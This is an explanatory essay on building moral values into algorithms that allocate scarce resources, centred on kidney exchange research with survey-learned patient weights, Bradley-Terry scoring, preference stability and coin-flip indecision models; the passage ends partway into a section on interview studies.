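# Can algorithms be trained to reflect human moral values when they allocate scarce resources?

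## The problem, and the ways to put moral values into an allocation rule

An allocation rule is a procedure, run by people or by a computer, that decides who receives a scarce resource. Hospitals, transplant agencies, housing offices and food banks all need one because they can't serve everyone who has a claim. The gap is large for organs. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) reports about 14,000 patients on the waiting list in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, and more than 110,000 in the United States, where 17 people die each day waiting for a transplant.

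Suppose one kidney becomes available and it suits two patients. Ana is 30 and has waited one year. Ben is 50 and has waited six. Their doctors expect a transplant to give Ana 20 more years of life and Ben 12. Doctors can supply these numbers, but no medical test can determine whether Ana's eight additional years of life outweigh Ben's five additional years on the list. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that no medical criteria for allocation are value-free, and that people who appeal to "medical need" as if it were a clinical fact have already judged what should count. A morally relevant attribute is a fact about a person that someone thinks should count, such as age or waiting time.

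### The main principles

Most arguments about Ana and Ben draw on a small stock of principles.

- Greatest benefit: the resource goes where it will save the most lives or the most years of life, which favours Ana.
- Greatest need: it goes to whoever will be worst off without it, which in transplant medicine usually means the sickest patient first.
- Equal treatment: people with equal claims get equal chances, for example through a lottery, and sex, ethnicity and income make no difference.
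- Waiting time: whoever joined the list first goes first, which favours Ben.
- Responsibility: people whose own choices helped to cause their need, for example through heavy drinking, go further down the list.

Each principle has known weaknesses. Persad and colleagues reject waiting time because well-off and well-informed people tend to reach the queue earlier. They also reject sickest-first because it ignores how well a patient will do after treatment and passes over people who are healthier today but may be worse off later. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute these judgments. There is more agreement that no single principle is enough. Bunnik argues that every organ transplantation system must respect equal treatment, and that the real conflict is between need and benefit, because the sickest patients often gain the least from an organ.

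Committees have sometimes done this weighing patient by patient. In the early 1960s the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center offered dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, on a machine that could take only three patients, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The county medical society appointed a lawyer, a banker, a labour leader, a housewife, a minister, a government worker and a surgeon to choose the patients. They worked anonymously and without pay, and were meant to be a "microcosm of society-at-large", according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. The members considered prognosis and current health, but also dependants and social worth, and critics objected that they favoured parents and churchgoers. One critic, quoted by Persad and colleagues, wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for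 a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". In 1972 a law opened dialysis to American citizens through Medicare, the public insurance programme, according to *What if some patients are more "important" than others?*.

### Why people hand such choices to computers

A committee needs time and a small number of cases. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, give three reasons why a moral decision might go to a computer instead. Some decisions come too fast for a person to step in, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. Others, such as which advertisement to show on a web page, are too small to justify anyone's attention individually, although together they may matter a great deal. Sometimes the moral choice involves a calculation that people cannot do.

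In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position. Swaps can also run in a ring through three or more patient-donor pairs. Finding the set of swaps that treats the most patients becomes extremely hard as the pool grows, so exchanges use software. Whoever writes the software must choose what it maximises, and the obvious choice, counting every transplant equally, is already a moral position. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017) suggests that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults, whereas a program that only counts transplants would always choose the 100 adults.

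### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build ethical behaviour into computer systems, sort their methods by where the values come from. Allen, Smit and Wallach used the labels top-down, bottom-up and hybrid in *Artificial Morality* (2005), and later authors have kept them.

In a top-down approach, designers start from an ethical theory or a set of rules and write it into the program. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) says this approach assumes that people already know enough about the subject and only need to translate that knowledge into a program. A transplant agency is working top-down if it ranks patients by expected years of life because its staff believe in maximising benefit. The main advantage is that outsiders can check the result. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that engineers have long verified programs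 made of explicit rules, but have had much less success with systems that learn from data.

The standard objection is that ethicists support different moral theories, and Freedman and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify programming one rather than another. Turning a theory into a program is also difficult. A program that maximises benefit has to list the options, estimate the expected benefit of each and choose the best. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* objects that this requires knowledge of every consequence and a common scale for comparing different people's benefits. This is less difficult in a narrow task such as ranking kidney patients, where the options are known and a few outcomes matter most, but somebody still has to decide whether a year on dialysis counts for as much as a year with a working kidney.

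In a bottom-up approach, developers state no moral theory in advance. They collect people's judgements about concrete cases and train a model to predict them. Freedman and colleagues liken this to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine with the mind of a child and then educate it. The usual objection is that a model trained on ordinary people's choices will pick up their prejudices along with their values. Such models can also be opaque, so that nobody can tell Ben why he came second. The training data also leaves some cases out. If no example included a patient who had once donated a kidney to a stranger, the model has learned nothing about whether that should count.

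Hybrid approaches specify some parts of the allocation rule and learn others from data, and designers differ on which parts should be learned. In their kidney exchange experiment, Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public which attributes ought to matter, then used other people's choices to estimate how much each combination of attributes should count. Since race was not among the attributes, the algorithm could not learn to use it directly, although the researchers concede that subtler bias could survive. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* proposes using explicit rules for the moral decision and machine learning only to estimate the quantities those rules require. In kidney allocation, machine learning could predict survival, while an explicit rule would set how much survival counts.

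Both arrangements still face some of the older objections. Somebody has to choose the rules, so the disagreement returns, and weights taken from data can reproduce the prejudices in that data. The labels are also used loosely. Freedman's thesis described an earlier version of the kidney work as bottom-up, while the 2020 paper calls it a hybrid.

### From judgements to a ranking

Whichever approach designers choose, they need a way to turn "age matters" or "waiting matters" into a ranking of patients. To illustrate the steps, we can add a third patient, Carol, who is 62, has waited three years, would gain seven years from a transplant, and will probably die within months without one.

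| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited | Close to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 1 | No |
| Ben | 12 | 6 | No |
| Carol | 7 | 3 | Yes |

A composite score adds up a patient's points for several attributes, and the number of points an attribute earns is its weight. Suppose the agency gives one point for each year of life gained, one point for each year waited, and ten points to anyone close to death. Ana then scores 21, Carol 20 and Ben 18. If the agency doubles the weight on waiting, Ben scores 24, Carol 23 and Ana 22, so the order reverses even though no medical fact has changed. Persad and colleagues observe that a points system could include almost any simple principle, so the moral argument is then over how to set the weights.

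Few people know how many points a year of waiting deserves, so researchers can infer the weights instead of asking for them outright. Preference elicitation means asking structured questions to infer what people value and how much. A common form is the pairwise comparison, in which people see two options and say which should be chosen. Ben has waited five years longer than Ana, and Ana would gain eight more years of life than Ben. Suppose someone who considers only these attributes, and adds them up as the score does, picks Ben. If *w* is the weight on a year of waiting and *b* is the weight on a year of life gained, then 5*w* is greater than 8*b*, so a year of waiting must count for more than 1.6 years of life gained. Further comparisons narrow the range. People's answers are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually look for the weights that make the whole set of answers most probable.

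People also disagree with one another. Combining their judgements into one decision or one set of weights is called aggregation. For example, five voters might rank the three patients.

| Voters | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Ana, Ben, Carol | Most years gained |
| Two | Ben, Carol, Ana | Longest wait |
| One | Carol, Ana, Ben | Closest to death, then years gained |

Majority voting between pairs of patients produces a majority cycle here. Ana beats Ben by three votes to two, Ben beats Carol by four to one, and Carol beats Ana by three to two. Every voter ranks the patients consistently, yet whichever patient receives the kidney, a majority would have preferred to give it to someone else.

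The Borda count avoids the cycle by giving an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Ben receives six points, Ana five and Carol four, so Ben gets the kidney, even though three of the five voters prefer Ana to him. If Carol receives an organ from another hospital and leaves the list, Ana has three points and Ben two, so the kidney goes to Ana. Carol's departure changes the choice between Ana and Ben, although she was not going to get this kidney.

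Combining the voters' weights into one composite score also prevents cycles, because numbers can always be ranked (or tie). But the first score above, which gave some weight to each of the three concerns, put Ana first, Carol second and Ben third, an order that none of the five voters chose. So even with honest answers from everybody, a designer must still choose how to combine them, and that choice can decide who gets the organ.

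### Three senses of "reflecting values"

To call such a rule faithful to human values can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

The most modest is prediction, where the rule picks the patients that people say they would pick. Researchers can test this by holding back some answers and checking how many the model gets right. Even then, the rule depends on whom researchers ask. Bunnik describes an Australian study in which the general public mostly ranked fairness principles highest, such as priority for the sickest and for those who had waited longest, while health professionals leaned towards getting the most benefit from each organ. A British study found the public more concerned with saving the most lives, and German patients in interviews gave priority to those with longer life expectancy and better quality of life after the operation. Bunnik concludes that there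 is no single public preference.

A more demanding standard is what people would endorse after hearing the relevant facts and thinking about the consequences. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* shows how far this can differ from a first answer. Participants discussing who should get treatment in a pandemic rejected a lottery as inappropriate when lives were at stake and preferred first come, first served. As the discussion went on, they began to worry that people with better access to a hospital would arrive sooner, and that the method would reinforce existing inequalities. A survey that recorded only their first answers would have missed these doubts. Freedman and colleagues similarly point out that people often show racial or gender bias that they reject and would not want a machine to copy.

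The last question is whether the values that people endorse are right, and Bunnik's example is responsibility. Surveys consistently find that the public wants "own fault" to count against a patient. Bunnik answers that public opinion does not settle what ought to happen. On this view, addiction is a treatable illness with causes largely outside the patient's control, so a rule that punishes drinkers is unjust even if it is popular. The argument is much stronger for alcohol than for a refused vaccination, which Bunnik also lists among the things the public holds against patients. Persad and colleagues are less categorical. They allow that people who made healthy choices might have some claim to reciprocity, but warn that checking how patients have lived would be intrusive and demeaning.

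## Kidney exchange: weights learned from survey answers

Kidney exchange is a convenient place to try the hybrid approach because many programmes already share the goal of arranging as many transplants as possible. Freedman and colleagues kept that goal and used people's moral judgements only to choose between equally large sets of transplants.

### Cycles, chains and the largest set of transplants

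*Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help. Surgeons in South Korea carried out the first donor swaps in 1991, and the Netherlands set up the first national programme in 2004.

Researchers describe the pool as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a patient paired with the donor who came forward for them. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. Freedman and colleagues use an example with three pairs.

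| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |

Donor 2 could give to patient 1 or patient 3, and donors 1 and 3 could each give to patient 2. The arrows form two cycles, one joining pairs 1 and 2 and the other pairs 2 and 3. Only one cycle can go ahead, because donor 2 has only one kidney to give.

A chain starts with a donor who has no patient in the pool and is willing to help a stranger. This donor gives to the first patient, whose own donor gives to the next, and so on until the last donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or waits for a later round. Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Most exchanges therefore limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Chains can be longer, since each patient receives a kidney before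 their donor gives one away.

The software must pick a set of cycles and chains in which no pair appears twice. It solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Every possible cycle or chain *c* has a weight *w*(*c*) and a variable *x*(*c*), which is 1 if the exchange goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The software finds the values of *x* that maximise the sum of all *w*(*c*) × *x*(*c*). For each pair, the *x* values of the cycles and chains that contain it can add up to no more than 1. If every transplant has a weight of 1, *w*(*c*) is the number of transplants in *c*, and the solution is the largest possible set of transplants. In the three-pair example, the best total is 2, and there are two ways to reach it.

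A computer can always find the best set of two-way swaps quickly. Allowing three-way cycles as well makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large pool. A pool of 100 pairs could contain up to 323,400 three-way cycles, and the computer has to find the best combination of them.

### Points set by a committee

Real programmes often give some transplants more weight than others. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs a national exchange in the United States, published a points table in *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019). Every match earns 100 points. A patient who registered before turning 18 adds another 100, a patient who once donated an organ adds 150, and each day of waiting adds 0.07. Patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney add much more, up to 2,000 points. The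 software then picks the set of exchanges with the highest total.

A match for one of these very hard-to-match patients earns 2,100 points, so it outweighs twenty matches that earn only the basic 100 each. The American programme can therefore arrange fewer transplants overall to reach a patient who may not get another chance.

Freedman and colleagues criticize committees for setting such weights in an ad hoc and often opaque way. The criticism is only partly fair to this table, which went through public comment in 2015 and is available in full. But the notice does not explain why a patient who would react to 98% of donors should get 1,250 points and one who would react to 99% should get 1,500. The researchers proposed estimating the weights from people's answers to moral questions.

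### What 100 people thought should count

The first survey had 100 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read a short description of the kidney waiting list, then each named four attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded matters the existing algorithm already handles, such as medical compatibility.

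| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three categories because support dropped sharply after them. They acknowledge that the counts reflect what came to people's minds. More participants might have accepted criminal record, for instance, if asked about it directly. The instructions also mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. "Expected future", which covers life expectancy and quality of life after surgery, got only eight mentions, but some of the 80 people who named age may have had that in mind.

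### Eight patients and 8,092 choices

To describe specific patients in the second survey, the researchers reduced each category to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 comparisons.

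Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one question, shown on a conference poster by Freedman and colleagues, the patients were a 70-year-old light drinker with no other major health problem and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Half of the participants saw each pair in the opposite order, in case position on the screen affected their choices. Participants took seven minutes on average to finish the survey, or about 15 seconds per choice, and the fastest took a minute and a half.

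### From choices to scores

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. If two patients have scores *a* and *b*, the modeled probability that a person picks the first is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The best-fitting scores are again those that make the observed choices most probable. Freedman and colleagues give the simplest case in the 2018 version of their paper, where two profiles are compared twice and each is chosen once, so their best-fitting scores are equal.

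Their fuller example has three patients, A, B and C, and 100 people compare each pair. A beats B 63 times, A beats C 72 times and B beats C 58 times. With A's score fixed at 1.00, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 64% of the time (1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57) ≈ 0.64), A beats C 71% of the time and B beats C 59% of the time. These predictions are close to the survey results but not exact, because two adjustable scores can't reproduce three separate results. Apart from rounding, the predictions do match each patient's total number of wins, which is 135 for A, 95 for B and 70 for C. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all three would leave every prediction unchanged.

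The eight profiles came out as follows.

| Rank | Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 2 | 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 3 | 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 4 | 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 5 | 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 6 | 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
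| 7 | 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The poster question pits rank 4 against rank 5, and the scores predict that about two people in three would choose the older patient.

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each attribute has its own separate effect. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's score by 0.089, heavy drinking multiplies it by 0.132 and skin cancer in remission by 0.291, so age counted most and cancer least. The ranking of the eight profiles is the same as in the table. (Readers who look up these scores should know that the published column seems to follow the profiles' identification numbers instead of the rows it stands beside. The multiplication only works in that order.)

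The scores don't show why people chose as they did. Somebody who passed over the heavy drinker may have blamed him for his illness, which is the "own fault" reasoning that Bunnik rejects, or may have expected the new kidney to fail sooner. These two reasons could lead to different answers about a patient who gave up drinking ten years ago.

The first profile scores more than four times as high as the second, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. A Bradley-Terry score reflects how consistently people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly. If almost everyone preferred a 30-year-old to an otherwise identical 31-year-old, the gap between their scores would be very large, even if everyone thought the one-year difference trivial.

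### Breaking a tie

The adapted program runs twice. The first run gives every transplant a weight of 1 and finds the largest number of transplants possible. The second run uses the patients' scores as weights, and its solution must contain at least as many transplants as the first run found.

Suppose that in the three-pair example, patient 1 is a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a score of 0.103, and patient 3 is a 70-year-old light drinker with a score of 0.070. Both are otherwise healthy. Patient 2, who receives a kidney either way, has the second profile and a score of 0.236. The first run finds that two transplants are possible. In the second run, the cycle with patient 1 scores 0.236 + 0.103 = 0.339 and the cycle with patient 3 scores 0.236 + 0.070 = 0.306, so patient 1 gets the kidney.

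The added constraint matters in another of their examples, where a three-way cycle and a two-way cycle share one patient. Suppose the other two patients in the larger cycle both have the lowest-ranked profile, and the other patient in the smaller cycle has the highest-ranked one. Without the shared patient, the smaller cycle scores 1.000 and the larger 0.006, so the smaller would win on scores alone. The adapted program still chooses the larger cycle because it treats one more person. Freedman and colleagues considered any other use of the scores inappropriate, since their survey never asked anyone to weigh different numbers of patients against each other.

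Letting the software break ties, in order to keep moral judgements out, wouldn't treat patients equally either. Barkel and colleagues describe research by Demeulemeester and others showing that a standard solver does not return all equally good solutions with the same probability. To give patients equal chances, a programme has to build them in, for example with a lottery.

### Who gained and who lost

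Freedman and colleagues tested their program on a simulated exchange modelled on the American one. On each simulated day some pairs arrived, some left, and the program looked for matches. The simulation then cancelled half of the matches to account for late medical problems and refusals. This is pessimistic by British standards, since Barkel and colleagues report that about 69% of the transplants selected in the UK between 2019 and 2023 went ahead. Freedman's team ran the standard and the adapted program 20 times each, over five simulated years.

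The standard and adapted programs both matched about 62% of pairs. Their rates could have differed, because the choice of patients on one day changes who is left in the pool on the next. The standard program matched every profile at roughly the same rate, while the adapted program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, meaning a patient with type O, a donor with type AB, or both. Type O patients can only receive kidneys from type O donors, and type AB donors can only give to type AB patients. Among the remaining pairs, both programs matched patients at similarly high rates whatever their profile. The new rule therefore greatly reduced a 70-year-old heavy drinker's chance of a match if the pair's blood types were hard to match, but barely reduced it otherwise.

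Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this counts for or against their method. There aren't enough kidneys for the patients who already face poor odds, so a lottery or a queue would also decide mainly among them. This partly answers the concern that it is unfair for a moral ranking to disadvantage people in this group.

### Why the order of the scores was enough

Because the size of the scores is hard to interpret, the researchers repeated the simulation with different weights. They kept the ranking but spaced the weights only 0.001 apart, from 1.000 for the first profile to 0.993 for the last. The program matched each profile at nearly the same rate as before. Other weights with the same ranking also made little difference, and the poster concludes that the order of the weights matters but the differences between them do not.

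This makes sense when two solutions differ by one patient, because only the order of the weights matters. Patient 1 has priority over patient 3 whether their weights are 0.103 and 0.070 or 0.998 and 0.997. When solutions differ by two patients, the sizes of the weights can matter too. For example, if one solution treats the first and last profiles and another treats the second and third, the first solution has the higher total under the survey scores (1.003 to 0.340), but the second solution has the higher total under the equal-step weights (1.997 to 1.993). The simulations suggest that such conflicts are too rare, or cancel out too evenly, to affect the overall rates.

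The poster's summary would be badly wrong for a program that could give up transplants. Using the survey scores, such a program would choose one patient with the top profile over four with the second profile, whose scores add up to only 0.945. Using the equal-step weights, it would always choose two patients over one, even though both sets of weights rank the profiles identically. OPTN's points allow trades between one patient and several, so the exact numbers in its table need a justification that Bradley-Terry scores from a survey like this one couldn't provide.

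Whether the number of transplants should always come first is a separate moral question, and Freedman and colleagues assumed that it should. Barkel and colleagues cite a study for the Dutch programme that tried giving priority to quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long patients live with how well. The change would have meant at most one fewer transplant a year and considerably increased the patients' expected benefit. Some people would surely accept that trade, but we can't tell how many from the kidney survey.

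### When people disagree

The scores for patients 1 and 3 predict that about 60% of people would choose patient 1. But the adapted program chooses patient 1 every time the two compete on these terms, so the views of the other 40% have no effect. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give those views some influence.

The new method uses the same survey answers but a different statistical model, the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes model, which economists use to estimate how tastes for products vary between consumers. The model represents a person's moral view as three weights, one for being 30, one for drinking rarely and one for having no other major health problem. It estimates the average of each weight among the people surveyed and how much it varies from person to person.

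Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the program draws one set of weights at random from this spread and attaches it to the pair. It uses these weights, which are not the views of the pair's own donor, to value each patient who could receive that donor's kidney. It then maximises the total value while still achieving the largest possible number of transplants. For example, if drinking has more weight than age in the set attached to pair 2, the program values patient 3 above patient 1 for that donor's kidney.

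To compare the methods, Freedman ranked each donation from 1 to 8 according to where the weights attached to it placed the patient's profile, with 1 the highest. Over 50 simulations of each program, the median of the average rank was 4.06 when all patients counted equally, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 3.24 with the varied weights. All three programs matched about 62% of patients. With the single set of scores, patients with the top profile almost always got a match. With the varied weights, each profile's match rate fell between its rates under the other two programs.

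Part of the improvement is built into the test, because the ranks come from the same randomly drawn weights that the new program is designed to satisfy and the other two don't use. The result would be more convincing if the people surveyed had looked at the results of all three programs and preferred the new one's.

Adding up the weights can also produce odd results. Suppose pair 2's weights give patient 1 a value of 0.5 and patient 3 a value of 0.8. Pair 1's weights give patient 2 a value of 0.9, and pair 3's give patient 2 only 0.3. The cycle of pairs 1 and 2 is then worth 1.4 and the cycle of pairs 2 and 3 is worth 1.1, so patient 1 gets a kidney instead of patient 3. Yet patient 2 would have received a kidney in either case, and the only weights the program used to compare patients 1 and 3 gave patient 3 the higher value.

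Drawing views at random amounts to a lottery among moral opinions, in which common opinions are more likely to win. Minority opinions win some of the time, which seems right if the disagreement is reasonable. But two patients with identical profiles may fare differently because of the draw. And anyone who considers one of these opinions a prejudice, such as the view that heavy drinkers deserve less help, will object to letting it win even occasionally.

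### From the survey to a real exchange

Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. Their online workers may not represent the public, and a real rule would need more than two values for age. Whoever sets the priorities should be able to get expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers would also involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff, although they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it matters that a patient has small children. They surveyed each person only once. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes collecting answers repeatedly to separate settled views from passing ones.

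*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that asking people to choose between two patients confuses means with ends. It argues that people should instead say what they want the whole system to achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery, and a computer should work out which patients to choose. To try this for heart transplants, the researchers had participants answer about 40 questions each, comparing hypothetical results for the whole system, and combined the answers into one set of weights. Judged by those weights, the current American policy achieved 66% of what would have been possible with perfect hindsight, and the researchers' policy achieved 95%. Some advantage was to be expected, since they designed their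 policy to score well on these weights.

The objection does apply to kidney exchange, because a person choosing between two patients for a single kidney can't account for how the choice affects later transplants. A donor with blood type O can help almost anyone, and using that donor today may prevent several transplants next month. Barkel and colleagues describe simulations in which programs that accounted for such effects arranged more transplants over time. But people may also care about how the system treats individuals. Someone could approve of the overall survival figures and still think it wrong to pass over a particular patient because of age, and questions about totals might not reveal that.

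No kidney exchange appears to have adopted weights learned from a survey, but such weights could play a small part in the national programmes of Spain and Britain. Spain's programme uses weights only to choose between solutions that tie on the number of transplants, the number of separate exchanges and the options for rescuing an exchange that fails. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs Britain's scheme, lists five criteria in strict order in its policy *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026). The first is the number of two-way exchanges, including three-way exchanges that could fall back on a two-way swap. The second is the total number of transplants, and the last is the points for individual patients.

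Patients earn 50 of those points for every earlier quarterly round they have taken part in, up to 50 for being hard to match, up to 15 for a good tissue match and 3 if the donors are close in age. The patient's own age and drinking don't affect the total. A patient who loses a tie in Britain therefore enters the next round with 50 more points, whereas under the rule Freedman and colleagues tested, a 70-year-old heavy drinker would have the same low score in every round.

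## Do people give stable answers? The kidney questions asked again

Freedman and colleagues' scores rest on the assumption that someone who chose the light drinker on Monday would have made the same choice on Friday. Several members of that team have since tested this assumption with other colleagues.

### The same pairs over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran ten online sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the attributes to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They expected participants to agree almost unanimously on three of the six pairs and to disagree on the other three. The results cover the participants who answered at least half of the questions, 19 of 30 in a first study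 and 52 of 82 in a second.

This was one of the disputed pairs in the second study.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after surgery | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A received 52.9% of the choices. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as how often a participant chose the patient they favored overall, so the lowest possible figure is 50%. Stability averaged at least 99% on the easy pairs, 86.4% on the pair above, and 85.8% and 87.9% on the other two disputed pairs. Only one pair in the first study really divided people, and stability there was 89.7%. So on disputed pairs, people departed from their usual answer between 10% and 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%, but its tables support the narrower one.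 Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

This measure makes people's answers look more stable than a comparison of two answers would. Someone who chooses Patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If a survey asks only once, researchers can't tell whether the answer is the person's usual one.

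Close calls seem to explain the changes better than haste does. On the pair above, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each person's answers and found that people changed their minds more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Part of this link may come from the fitting itself, because inconsistent answers also pull the estimated scores together.

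The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves so little more than with strangers. But the comparison is uneven, because each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all of their sessions. The team also simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, and models of their separate sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. About half of the apparent change between sessions could therefore come from having too few answers.

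For questions with a clear answer, a single session may be enough. For hard questions with high stakes, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people again on different days. Pooling many people's answers also helps, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it can't make a result as close as 52.9% to 47.1% reliable. Researchers also can't leave out the close calls. Everyone agrees about the easy pairs, whatever their exact weights, so the close calls provide most of the information about how much one attribute counts against another.

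### An option to flip a coin

A person who picks Patient A on Tuesday and Patient B on Thursday may think the two have equal claims, but most surveys give people no way to say so. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 people 15 kidney questions and gave 62 of them the option of choosing by coin flip. Below, the "majority patient" is the one who received more votes on a given question.

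| | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |
| 62 people who could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If people asked for a coin flip only when they thought the patients equal, they would split evenly when they had to choose. Dividing the 275 coin flips evenly gives the majority patient 77% of the votes, and leaving them out gives 89%. Among people who had no coin option, the figure was 83%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of counting at the usual standards of statistical significance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who asked for a coin flip would have chosen the majority patient if they had to choose.

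In the most striking example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose a patient overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, while most of those who were allowed to flip a coin instead did so. A model trained on the forced choices would learn that one extra drink a week is nearly always enough to deny a patient the kidney, which few participants seem to have believed.

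McElfresh and colleagues built mathematical models of several reasons people may have for refusing to choose. Each model assumes that a person assigns values *u*(A) and *u*(B) to the two patients and has a threshold *t*.

- In the main difference-based model, the person flips a coin if the gap between *u*(A) and *u*(B) is smaller than *t*.
- In one desirability-based model, the person flips a coin if both values are below *t*, because neither patient has a good enough claim.
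- In the other desirability-based model, the person flips a coin if both values are well above *t*, because both patients have strong claims.

A conflict-based model adds the rule that people flip a coin unless one patient is better on every attribute. All the models include random noise, so they predict the probability of a coin flip. Without the noise, they would predict these answers for two pairs of patients with the same gap in value.

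| Values of the two patients | Difference (*t* = 0.2) | Neither good enough (*t* = 0.5) | Both strong (*t* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | Coin | Choose | Coin |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | Coin | Coin | Choose |

In a larger survey, 132 people answered 40 questions each and could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, which 106 of them did at least once. The researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The difference-based model did best for 29 people, the "both strong" model for 22, the "neither good enough" model for 8 and the conflict-based model for none. An odd variant in which people flip a coin when the patients differ greatly did best for 11. A small neural network did best for 30, but it doesn't explain their indecision.

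So no single explanation fits everyone, and with 20 test answers per person, small differences between models don't mean much. The "both strong" model also came first for only 1 of 132 people in a second group, who had no coin option. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may reason differently when a coin is available, or that their own assumptions about forced choices are wrong.

Adding a coin-flip option is an easy way to improve a survey, but the designer must then decide how the allocation rule should treat that answer. A lottery would suit someone who thinks both claims are equally strong. Someone who is reluctant to "play god", a reaction the researchers mention from earlier psychology, might prefer to leave the decision to a doctor. Large language models present the opposite problem. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that these models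 rarely choose a coin flip even when they can.

### Thresholds instead of weights

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how people reach their answers. The participants imagined joining a hospital committee to help design its rules for allocating kidneys. They said which attributes should count, then explained their choice of patient in each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from earlier work by Boerstler's team, in which many people had changed their answers.

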